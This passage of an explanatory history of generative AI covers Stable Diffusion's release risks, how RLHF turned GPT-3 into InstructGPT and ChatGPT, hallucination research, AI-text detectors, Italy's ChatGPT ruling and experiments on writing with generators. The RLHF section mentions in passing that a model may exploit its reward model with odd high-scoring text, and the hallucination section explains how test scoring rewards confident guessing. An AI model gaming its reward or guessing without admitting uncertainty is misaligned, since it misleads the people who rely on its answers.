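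As OpenAI had argued when it chose to host GPT-3, a company can cut off users of a hosted model but can't recall a downloaded one. Midjourney suspends accounts, and in autumn 2026 it added a button for appeals, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026). It can also fix a fault for all users at once. Still, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found it easy to make racist and conspiratorial pictures with Midjourney.

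Before Stable Diffusion's release, Rombach and colleagues had warned in 2021 that cheaper generators would make it easier to spread manipulated pictures, and that faked images harm women disproportionately. In August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported controversy over the planned release, because Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. People later used open generators to make sexual abuse images, including images of children.

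### Harm beyond existing tools

A list of possible abuses doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model, because people could already commit many of them. Policy researchers therefore often ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both terms have to account for the defences people would have at the time, such as programs that detect fakes. A fair decision also compares the result with the marginal benefit, since an open model is worth less to researchers who already have a similar one.

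In 2022, Stable Diffusion probably added only modestly to the risk from fake photographs of a president, because a skilled Photoshop user could already make a better one, and a single convincing fake can reach millions of people. For harassment of private individuals, the number of possible forgers matters more than the quality of the best forgery. Few people had an enemy with the skill and patience to forge dozens of pictures of them, but a free program that could learn a face from a handful of photographs gave many more people that ability.

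The answer also depends on what counts as an existing tool. After Stable Diffusion's release, a second open generator of the same quality added little risk by this measure. But several small improvements could each pass the test and together make abuse much easier. Developers can correctly reply that withholding the next model would not remove the ones already in circulation, but this makes the first release in a series especially important.

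Stability AI had planned to open Stable Diffusion in stages and first gave the weights to just over a thousand researchers. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened, before the public release on August 22. Because copies were already circulating, cancelling that release would have kept the model from law-abiding users more effectively than from anyone determined to misuse it.

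## November 2022 to 2023: GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

On November 30, 2022, four weeks after opening DALL-E 2 to developers, OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT on a free web page. It wrote by predicting one token at a time, as GPT-3 and BLOOM did, but it usually responded to a question with an answer. The difference came from a second stage of training, which OpenAI had already tried on GPT-3 and described in March 2022.

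### How a text predictor became an assistant

A model trained on web pages learns what tends to come next on a web page, which may not be what the user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, wrote about the frog.

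The further training had three steps. In the first, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to sample prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers. It had hired the contractors after testing how well they recognised harmful text. Some of the roughly 13,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up others.

In the second step the contractors ranked answers that the model had written. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. It used the pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. For each pair, training reduces

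loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer the contractor preferred and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. In effect the reward model has put the chance that a person prefers the first answer at 82%. If it had given the scores the other way round, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would push the two scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference counts, and adding ten to every score would change nothing.

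The third step needs no new human judgements. The model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The danger is that the reward model only estimates what people like. Given enough practice, the language model may find odd texts that score well and that no one would want to read. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first step:

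R = r(x, y) − β · log[π_new(y|x) / π_first(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that each version of the model assigns to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1 and the new version is 20 times as likely as the old one to write an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. If that answer scores 2.0, its reward falls to 1.7. An answer the old version would rarely write therefore has to score very well to justify making it much more likely.

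Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The basic version made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the third step.

### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples, but the contractors still chose InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The first and third steps of the extra training took about 0.13% and 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

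BigScience had tried another way to make models follow instructions, training T0 and later BLOOMZ on existing research datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0's data, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 79 ± 4% of the time. Classifying text and answering factual questions, which are typical tasks in such datasets, made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT because many of its training prompts came from the same OpenAI service as the test prompts, though from different customers.

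InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as many when given no such instruction, and considerably more when told to be toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

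It also had trouble with foolish questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it explained at length why nobody could know. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to hedge because OpenAI had told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

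The "human feedback" came from about 40 people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written instructions. They agreed with one another on which answer was better about 73% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, liked InstructGPT just as much, so the model had not simply learned the first group's tastes. But both groups came from the same agencies, and over 96% of the training data was in English.

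### Which models were GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's name for a series of models trained on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. It included code-davinci-002, which simply predicted text and was suited to completing programs, and two models that followed instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in the same week as ChatGPT. According to a post by the data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, only text-davinci-003 had gone through full RLHF. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that scored highly.

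ChatGPT was another member of the GPT-3.5 series. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that the underlying model had finished training in early 2022 and that ChatGPT was trained with the same method as InstructGPT, but on different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. To collect rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and had the trainers rank several alternatives to it.

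OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its training text or the number of trainers, and no paper on GPT-3.5 followed.

### A free page with a text box

Outsiders had been able to use models of this kind for most of 2022. OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021, and customers could try the models on a test page called the Playground. But they paid by the token and had to choose a model and its settings, then paste in any earlier text they wanted the model to consider. ChatGPT was free during what OpenAI called a research preview, and users didn't have to choose a model or settings. The program also sent the earlier part of the conversation to the model with each new message, so a user who disliked a letter ChatGPT had written could type "shorter, and less formal".

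ChatGPT had no waiting list and was open to anyone with an account on its first day, in countries where OpenAI offered the service. OpenAI had taken almost six months to open DALL-E 2 to everyone. It still presented ChatGPT's release as a step in a gradual process, informed by lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its model for code. A separate program warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content, and users could report bad answers for a chance to win up to $500 in API credits.

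ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022). GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the five-day figure, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated the 100 million. The models had changed only modestly during 2022, so most of this growth probably came from the free web page and the conversation format.

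OpenAI introduced a paid subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on February 1, 2023. On March 1 it opened the chatbot's model to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, at $0.002 per thousand tokens (about 750 words), a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. OpenAI said it could charge less because it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December.

### What it could write

In the first days, people posted many samples of ChatGPT's output on social media. The programmer Thomas Ptacek asked for a biblical verse, in the style of the King James Bible, explaining how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR, and the result was fluent and funny. Others got school essays, cover letters, lesson plans and working programs. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early review of such tests, found the writing more polished and coherent than that of earlier models, but with many of the same weaknesses.

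OpenAI illustrated the progress from InstructGPT to ChatGPT with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come in 2015.

Another of OpenAI's own samples shows a subtler problem. A user pasted in part of a program that wasn't reporting its errors. ChatGPT sensibly asked for more context, then suggested that the program never closed a channel and supplied a line to close it, but the user's code already contained an instruction to do so. The answer sounded competent, and a reader would have had to check it against the code to notice the mistake.

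Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers from ChatGPT within a week of the launch. Its moderators said that too many of the answers were wrong but looked right, and that people could post them far faster than volunteers could check them.

### Why it invented facts and sources

In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done his research with ChatGPT. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered yes. In June, a federal judge in New York fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

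Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. A citation of an American court case has a regular form, with two names, a volume, an abbreviation and a page number. A language model learns this form from thousands of examples. But there is no pattern to which case appears on which page, so the model can get that right only if it has retained that particular fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Three of the four work at OpenAI. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true, in a test where half the statements are true and half are random errors. If someone used the model's own probabilities to make these judgements, then, apart from small corrections,

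rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging

So if the judgements were wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model wrote would be false. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the judgements can be little better than chance. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to a model that has only been through pretraining and imitates its training text well, even if every sentence in that text is true. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

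Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the usual tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

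OpenAI's launch post had given other reasons why ChatGPT's false answers were hard to prevent. There was no source of truth to check its answers against during reinforcement learning, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Even a correct answer written by a trainer could teach the model to make unfounded claims, if the answer contained a fact the model hadn't learned.

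In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. Each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. ChatGPT, by then running on the newer GPT-4o, named the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

### How newer models compare

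Web search makes unsupported claims much less common, but many remain. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held 950 conversations with each model about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and required a source for every factual claim except in the programming conversations. An automatic judge then looked up the sources. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, made unsupported claims about 60% of the time without web search and 30% with it. Often the source existed but did not contain what the model attributed to it, an error readers can find only by opening the source. The judge agreed with human checkers on this kind of error in 88% of cases, so the rates are approximate. They are also higher than they would be in everyday use, because the questions were deliberately hard.

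*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on academic writing and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini's rate may be low partly because it supplied far fewer references than most of the models. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tested whether the software packages that models recommend exist. It invented 3.63% of the package names, while the worst model, GPT-5.4-mini, invented 5.02%. A model may therefore be reliable about one kind of fact but not another. The best model of 2024 had invented 3.59% of package names, so there was practically no progress on this test in two years. Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can register one that models often invent and wait for people to install the package.

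Models have improved much more at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* consists of factual questions in many fields, and is scored by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got ten wrong and declined 30 would score 50. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored about 5. A year later Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, and the rise suggests that developers can reduce guessing when a test penalises it.

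Models can also detect what other models have made up. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), all but the smallest of the models tested found more than 80% of the non-existent court cases in legal texts. They would probably have caught the fake cases in the Avianca brief. None could reliably spot a wrong page reference, because the page numbers of many decisions are available only in paid databases.

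### School bans and text detectors

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school network in December 2022, and New York City, the largest school district in the United States, did so in January 2023. New York's education department cited harm to learning and doubts about accuracy. The block covered only school devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on their phones. In May the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban. He wrote that the initial reaction had been fearful and had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and that schools would now teach about it.

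Many teachers turned to programs designed to detect machine-written text. Edward Tian, a Princeton student, released one of the first, GPTZero, in January 2023. Several of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. Language models choose likely words, so the detectors treat very predictable text as a sign of machine writing. But people who write in a second language also tend to use common words and simple constructions, so detectors can mistake their work for a machine's.

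In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

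To test whether vocabulary caused the false alarms, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice of the TOEFL essays, and the false alarm rate fell from 61% to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. A student could therefore avoid being wrongly flagged by having ChatGPT revise an essay. The samples were small and detectors have changed since, so the 61% rate shouldn't be applied to current products. The vocabulary experiment is better evidence that word choice affects detection, because it changed the wording and kept the content much the same.

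OpenAI published its own AI-text detector on January 31, 2023. By the company's figures, it recognised 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, in a class of 30 where three pupils had used ChatGPT, it would on average catch fewer than one of the three and wrongly flag two or three of the others. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

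### Italy's block and the annulled fine

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that press reports of the fault led the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation on its own initiative. On March 30 the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions.

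ChatGPT became available again in Italy at the end of April. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and had added a form that let people in the European Union refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had begun training the models behind ChatGPT without first establishing a legal basis for using personal data. It also found that OpenAI had not told people clearly enough how it used their data, had no system for checking users' ages, had not reported the March fault to the authority, and had not run a public information campaign as ordered. OpenAI now had to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The company called the decision "disproportionate"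 and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision against OpenAI because the Italian authority, the Garante, had not been competent to make it. Under European data protection law, a company with an establishment in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator when its activities cross borders. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had already ended, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing matters. The court held that the law made no such distinction, that competence depended on the situation at the time of the final decision in November 2024,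 and that the Garante should have handed over everything. The judge didn't examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, so the ruling may have left no regulator able to pursue the case. A company could launch a product from outside the EU, wait for investigations to begin, and then open an office in one member state to stop them. The court did have a practical argument, since other national regulators had passed their own files on OpenAI to Ireland, but those transfers achieve little if the Irish regulator cannot act on them.

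The fine had been the only final decision of its kind against a generative AI service in Europe. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), soon after the ruling the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

### The end of GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT until July 2024, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o mini. Developers could use it through OpenAI's API for two more years. OpenAI scheduled two older versions to shut down on September 28, 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo itself on October 23, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retirement dates. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns. It had removed DALL-E 2 from the API on May 12.

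GPT-3.5 is no longer available because OpenAI retired it and never released its weights. The only exception is that OpenAI sometimes lets a customer pay for dedicated computers to keep a retired model running. Researchers can still download BLOOM and the first Stable Diffusion and repeat any 2022 test of them, but they can't rerun the many 2023 studies that used GPT-3.5, including experiments on how it affected people's writing.

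## From 2023: experiments on writing and making images with a generator

One of the earliest experiments with GPT-3.5 tested ordinary office writing. It ran from January 27 to February 21, 2023, ending less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Later experiments covered short stories, product ideas and pictures, mostly with newer models. Much of this research concerns the claims that generators help beginners most and that they make people's work more alike.

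### Office writing with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something.

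Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written it. Participants earned a bonus for good grades.

The control group took 27 minutes on average over the second task, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. The ChatGPT group's grades were also 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it lets researchers compare results from different scales:

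effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

If the grades follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.45 means the average text from the ChatGPT group was better than about 67% of the control group's texts. The effect of actually using ChatGPT was probably larger, since a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it, and 10% to 20% of the control group did.

ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was 0.14. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points on the second, while people with high grades kept their high grades, and both saved about ten minutes.

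But the gap narrowed largely because people handed in ChatGPT's writing instead of their own. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. About half said they had edited the text, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Longer editing did not lead to better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this "passive pasting" and suggests it explains much of the levelling in simple writing tasks. Although the weaker writers submitted better documents, the experiment gives no reason to think their own writing had improved.

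The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they required clear, fairly general prose and did not depend on precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Newer models make fewer factual errors and can search the web, so the exact savings of early 2023 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Short stories from borrowed ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of the people who could ask for an idea did so.

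Another 600 people rated six stories each, before learning whether the writers had had access to AI. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, whether it could become a book and whether a publisher would be likely to develop it. Access to one AI idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7% compared with stories by people working alone. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories any higher.

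Before writing, participants had taken a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. A program scored the words by how far apart their embeddings were, so "apple, justice, galaxy" would score higher than "cat, dog, mouse". Among people with low scores, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them roughly level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. "Less creative" here means worse at this word test, and because participants weren't selected for writing experience, the study doesn't show how novelists would have fared.

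To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding e and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group:

similarity of story i = 100 × cos(e_i, average of the others)

Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on a 100-point scale, but they equal 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written without AI. Stories by writers with access were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the tool but readers have a narrower choice of stories.

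### Do beginners gain most?

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. On average, people with AI help did better on creative tasks than people without it (effect size 0.27, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). AI alone did about as well as people alone (effect size −0.05).

The average gain for laypeople was much higher, at 0.65, while academics and business people gained nothing measurable. This is weak evidence that beginners benefit most, because all seven comparisons with laypeople used GPT-3.5 and six of them came from a single study. The difference could be due to the participants' inexperience, the model or the tasks. The same problem may explain the odd finding that GPT-3.5 helped people more than GPT-4 did (0.59 against 0.09). Even the overall gain of 0.27 becomes statistically indistinguishable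 from zero when certain individual studies are left out.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had been active for an average of 22 years, with 49 laypeople of similar education and language background. All used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. In one task, they had two minutes and 30 words to describe a given picture so that the generator would copy it as closely as possible. In another, they had to produce a picture as different as possible from the one shown, but the program fixed the opening words of the prompt. The generator returned four pictures each time, and the participant chose one.

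The researchers scored the pictures by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Artists did better on both tasks, by 0.03 in copying and 0.02 in diverging. These differences are small, since an average artist's copy of one of the pictures scored about 0.9. Being an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in copying and 1% in diverging. The artists were no better at choosing among the four results, though these were usually so similar that the choice made little difference.

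Eisenmann and colleagues recruited the artists mainly through one researcher's contacts, and 22% of them waived their fee, so some may have tried harder. The experiment shows that artists keep an advantage when they use a generator. But no group drew by hand, so it can't show how much smaller that advantage is than with a pencil, where it would presumably be very large.

GPT-4o also did both tasks, writing prompts for the same generator. It copied about as well as the artists and on average diverged further than either group, although people made the best individual pictures. A picture that is far from a photograph of a car by CLIP's measure isn't necessarily interesting.

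*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) compared designing with an image generator to the more usual method of browsing existing projects on the architecture website ArchDaily. The generator did not broadly improve the designs, though it helped novices somewhat. According to *Artly* (2026), a study of a program that gives digital artists feedback, several experiments show novices gaining more from AI, yet experts often still get better results with it. Both can be true because a novice may improve a great deal and still be behind an expert.

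The type of task seems to matter most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* concludes that less skilled people gain most when a task is well defined, while more skilled people tend to gain more when it is complex and open-ended. Writing a press release is a well-defined task, and a beginner can paste in a good one from the generator. With a vague brief, someone still has to decide what would count as good. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) also disputes the idea of a general levelling effect, based on an experiment on work in the United Kingdom.

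### Do generators make work more alike?

Holzner and colleagues found that ideas were much less varied when people used AI, with an average effect size of −0.86. That average comes from only six comparisons in four studies. Two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser, so the average does not independently confirm their result.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) provides better evidence. In its first trial, 200 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, and in its second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group wrote alone, and the other half had to use GPT-5 Mini at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked. Some participants could earn a bonus for technical quality, while the others competed for a limited number of bonuses for originality.

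Most people with access to the AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many began with "I woke up in". People then rewrote the drafts or asked for changes. Measured with embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted. Earlier experiments that only let people take an idea or accept a suggestion may therefore have overstated how much AI makes people's writing alike.

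Even after editing, texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written by people alone in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the stories, the similarity in wording had practically disappeared, but the narratives and style were still similar. Evidently, people can change a draft's sentences more easily than its underlying story.

Rewarding originality helped. In the camera pitches, it made texts written with AI more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than texts by people alone. The effect on the stories pointed the same way but could have been chance. To see how people achieved this, Jo and Raghavan calculated what share of each text came from the AI:

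adoption = word sequences first written by the AI / all word sequences in the text

In the median pitch, this share was 87% when the bonus rewarded quality and 67% when it rewarded originality. The story writers who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. But they chose how much to keep, and they may have been more independent writers to begin with. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text and wrote more similar stories, so practice with the tool doesn't seem to reduce the similarity.

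Using generators often makes work more uniform, but this isn't inevitable and depends partly on the tool's design and who uses it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied characters makes people's ideas less alike, but takes more computing. In the picture experiment, the artists' pictures were more varied as a group than those of the laypeople or GPT-4o, even though all used the same generator.

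### When the tool is gone

Experiments have found evidence that people who work with a generator every day may lose the ability to work without it, but also that they may learn from it.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with GPT-4o, involving 1,100 people in total. In one, participants had two minutes to think of unusual uses for an object such as a tyre or a shoe. They did this three times. Each time, some saw seven ready-made ideas, others saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, they all tried a new object without help. A model trained on human ratings scored the originality of their ideas.

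In the final round, people who had seen strategies were less original than the control group, who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group. GPT-4o's ideas scored nearly half a point higher on the five-point originality scale than the ones these people had submitted, so they had made limited use of the help.

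The other experiment used puzzles in which people look for one word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received hints from GPT-4o later scored 10.6 percentage points lower when working alone than people who had received no help. This result casts some doubt on the popular view that AI should coach people instead of giving them answers.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in three experiments with 1,222 people, though in fractions and reading comprehension rather than writing. In the first, people who had just had help from GPT-5 solved 57% of the final fraction problems without it, compared with 74% in the control group. This comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few earlier problems, and weak participants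 in the AI group could avoid exclusion by using GPT-5's answers. A second experiment tested everyone before offering help, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. Most people in the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They did worst, while those who said they had asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

In studies of writing itself, people have often benefited from using AI. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that practising cover letters with an AI tool can help people write better. People asked to forecast the result had expected those who practised with the tool to learn less than those who practised without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. The essays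 written with AI were hardly better. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had used it did better on style and relevance. They also kept an advantage of about 0.27 standard deviations on tests of the topic. The later gains in writing were larger among students who had asked the AI to explain things than among those who had it write text.

These results don't support a simple rule that hints are good and answers are bad. Kumar's participants had two minutes to apply a fixed list of strategies they had not asked for, whereas Contractor and Reyes's students could ask about whatever they didn't understand. Lira and colleagues suggest that AI can teach through ready-made answers, by giving people good examples adapted to their own case.

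Few of the studies followed people for long. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) ran for seven days and contacted participants again after a month. It concluded that their extra creativity disappeared without ChatGPT, while their ideas remained more alike. It had only 61 students, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

### What short paid tasks leave out

Many people in these experiments were strangers on a website who wrote one or two short texts for a few dollars. They had no reputation to protect, no regular readers and no editor. Participants whose pay depended on a general grade had reason to write whatever most graders would like, rather than develop a recognisable voice as a columnist would. Jo and Raghavan showed that even a modest change in the bonus alters how people use AI.

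Time savings also depend on the situation. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, professionals finished 40% sooner with ChatGPT. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, story writers, who had a 20-minute limit and kept revising, took 18.6 minutes with AI and 20.6 without it.

When Noy and Zhang followed up two months later, 42% of participants who had been offered ChatGPT in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. Among people who weren't using it two weeks after the experiment, about a third said it wasn't useful for their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or their company.

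A short experiment also can't show how employers and buyers will react. If a press release takes 16 minutes instead of 27, a company might order more releases or employ fewer writers. Only data from real workplaces and marketplaces can show which happens.

### Blind comparisons of poems and fiction

People judge a work differently when they think a machine made it. In *Humans versus AI*, researchers took two abstract paintings by human artists and randomly labelled one as AI-made. People tended to prefer the one labelled as human-made. For this reason, researchers measuring the quality of generated work usually hide where it came from.

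Porter and Machery (2024) did this with poems. They had GPT-3.5 write five poems in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used its first attempts without choosing the best. They then showed 1,634 people ten poems each, half by the real poet and half by GPT-3.5, and asked which were which. People answered correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

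In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. GPT-3.5's poems scored about one point higher than human-written poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale. Poems scored 0.8 points lower when people were told that AI, rather than a person, had written them. Originality was the only quality on which GPT-3.5's poems had no significant advantage.

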